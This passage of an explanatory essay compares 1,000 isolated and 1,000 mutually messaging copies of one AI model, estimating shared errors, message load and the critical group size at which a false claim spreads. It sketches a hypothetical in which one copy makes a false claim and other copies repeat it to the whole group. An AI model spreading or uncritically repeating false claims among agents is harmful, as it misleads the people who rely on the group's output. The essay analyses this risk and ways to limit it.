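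But this advice doesn't depend on blood vessels or cities. West's work adds particular exponents and explanations for them, which have no clear counterpart in AI deployments. Applying the 3/4 law to AI also means relying on a disputed theory of metabolism, one based on branching supply networks that AI deployments lack.

Probability and network theory already explain the better-supported effects of size in AI, such as rare failures, clustered errors and critical sizes. Developers can measure the quantities these theories use in an AI system, such as a failure rate or the number of other agents each agent reads.

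### A thousand copies, separate or connected

Two hypothetical deployments each run 1,000 copies of the same model. In the first, each copy answers its own users and has no contact with the others. In the second, the copies also exchange messages across all 499,500 possible pairs.

Some effects of size are the same in both deployments. If each of the 1,000 copies answers 100 queries a day and one query in 100,000 fails, each deployment will have about one such failure a day. In either deployment, the copies will tend to make the same errors as each other, and an update that introduces a fault will reach every copy.

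Other effects occur only when copies exchange messages. Suppose one copy makes a false claim, and each copy that reads it has a 1% chance of believing it and passing it on. The claim goes no further in the separate deployment, but in the connected one 999 other copies read it and about ten repeat it to everyone else, so it will probably persuade nearly the whole group. In a connected group of 50, the first copy would persuade about 0.5 others on average, and the claim would usually die out. The critical size is about 100 copies, where each believer persuades one more on average. A test with 50 copies could therefore miss the problem.

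| Claim about size | 1,000 separate copies | 1,000 copies that all exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| More queries make a rare failure more likely to occur | true | true |
| Copies of one model share errors | true | true, and discussion can make their answers more alike |
| Each copy has more to read as the group grows | false | true, up to 999 messages a round |
| A mistake can spread once the group passes a critical size | false | true, if readers may repeat it |
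| The group can have a collective bias | false | possible |
| Output must follow an exponent of 3/4 or 1.15 | false | false |

The connected deployment could limit how many copies read each message. If each copy's messages reached only ten others, a false claim would persuade 0.1 others on average, whether the deployment had 50 copies or a million. The limit would also make useful discoveries spread less easily.

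Full contact may be impractical in any case. If each message were 100 tokens long, every copy would have to read about 100,000 tokens in each round. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. With that many agents, there are nearly 50 million possible pairs. In Zarov and colleagues' own organisations, agents could follow a channel in full, receive only short previews, or mute it.

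They also compared separate and connected copies directly, though with far fewer agents. Across 12 benchmarks, an organisation scored about the same on average as selecting the best answer from eight copies that worked independently. The organisation's calculated running time was just over half as long. At this size, communication saved time but didn't produce better answers.
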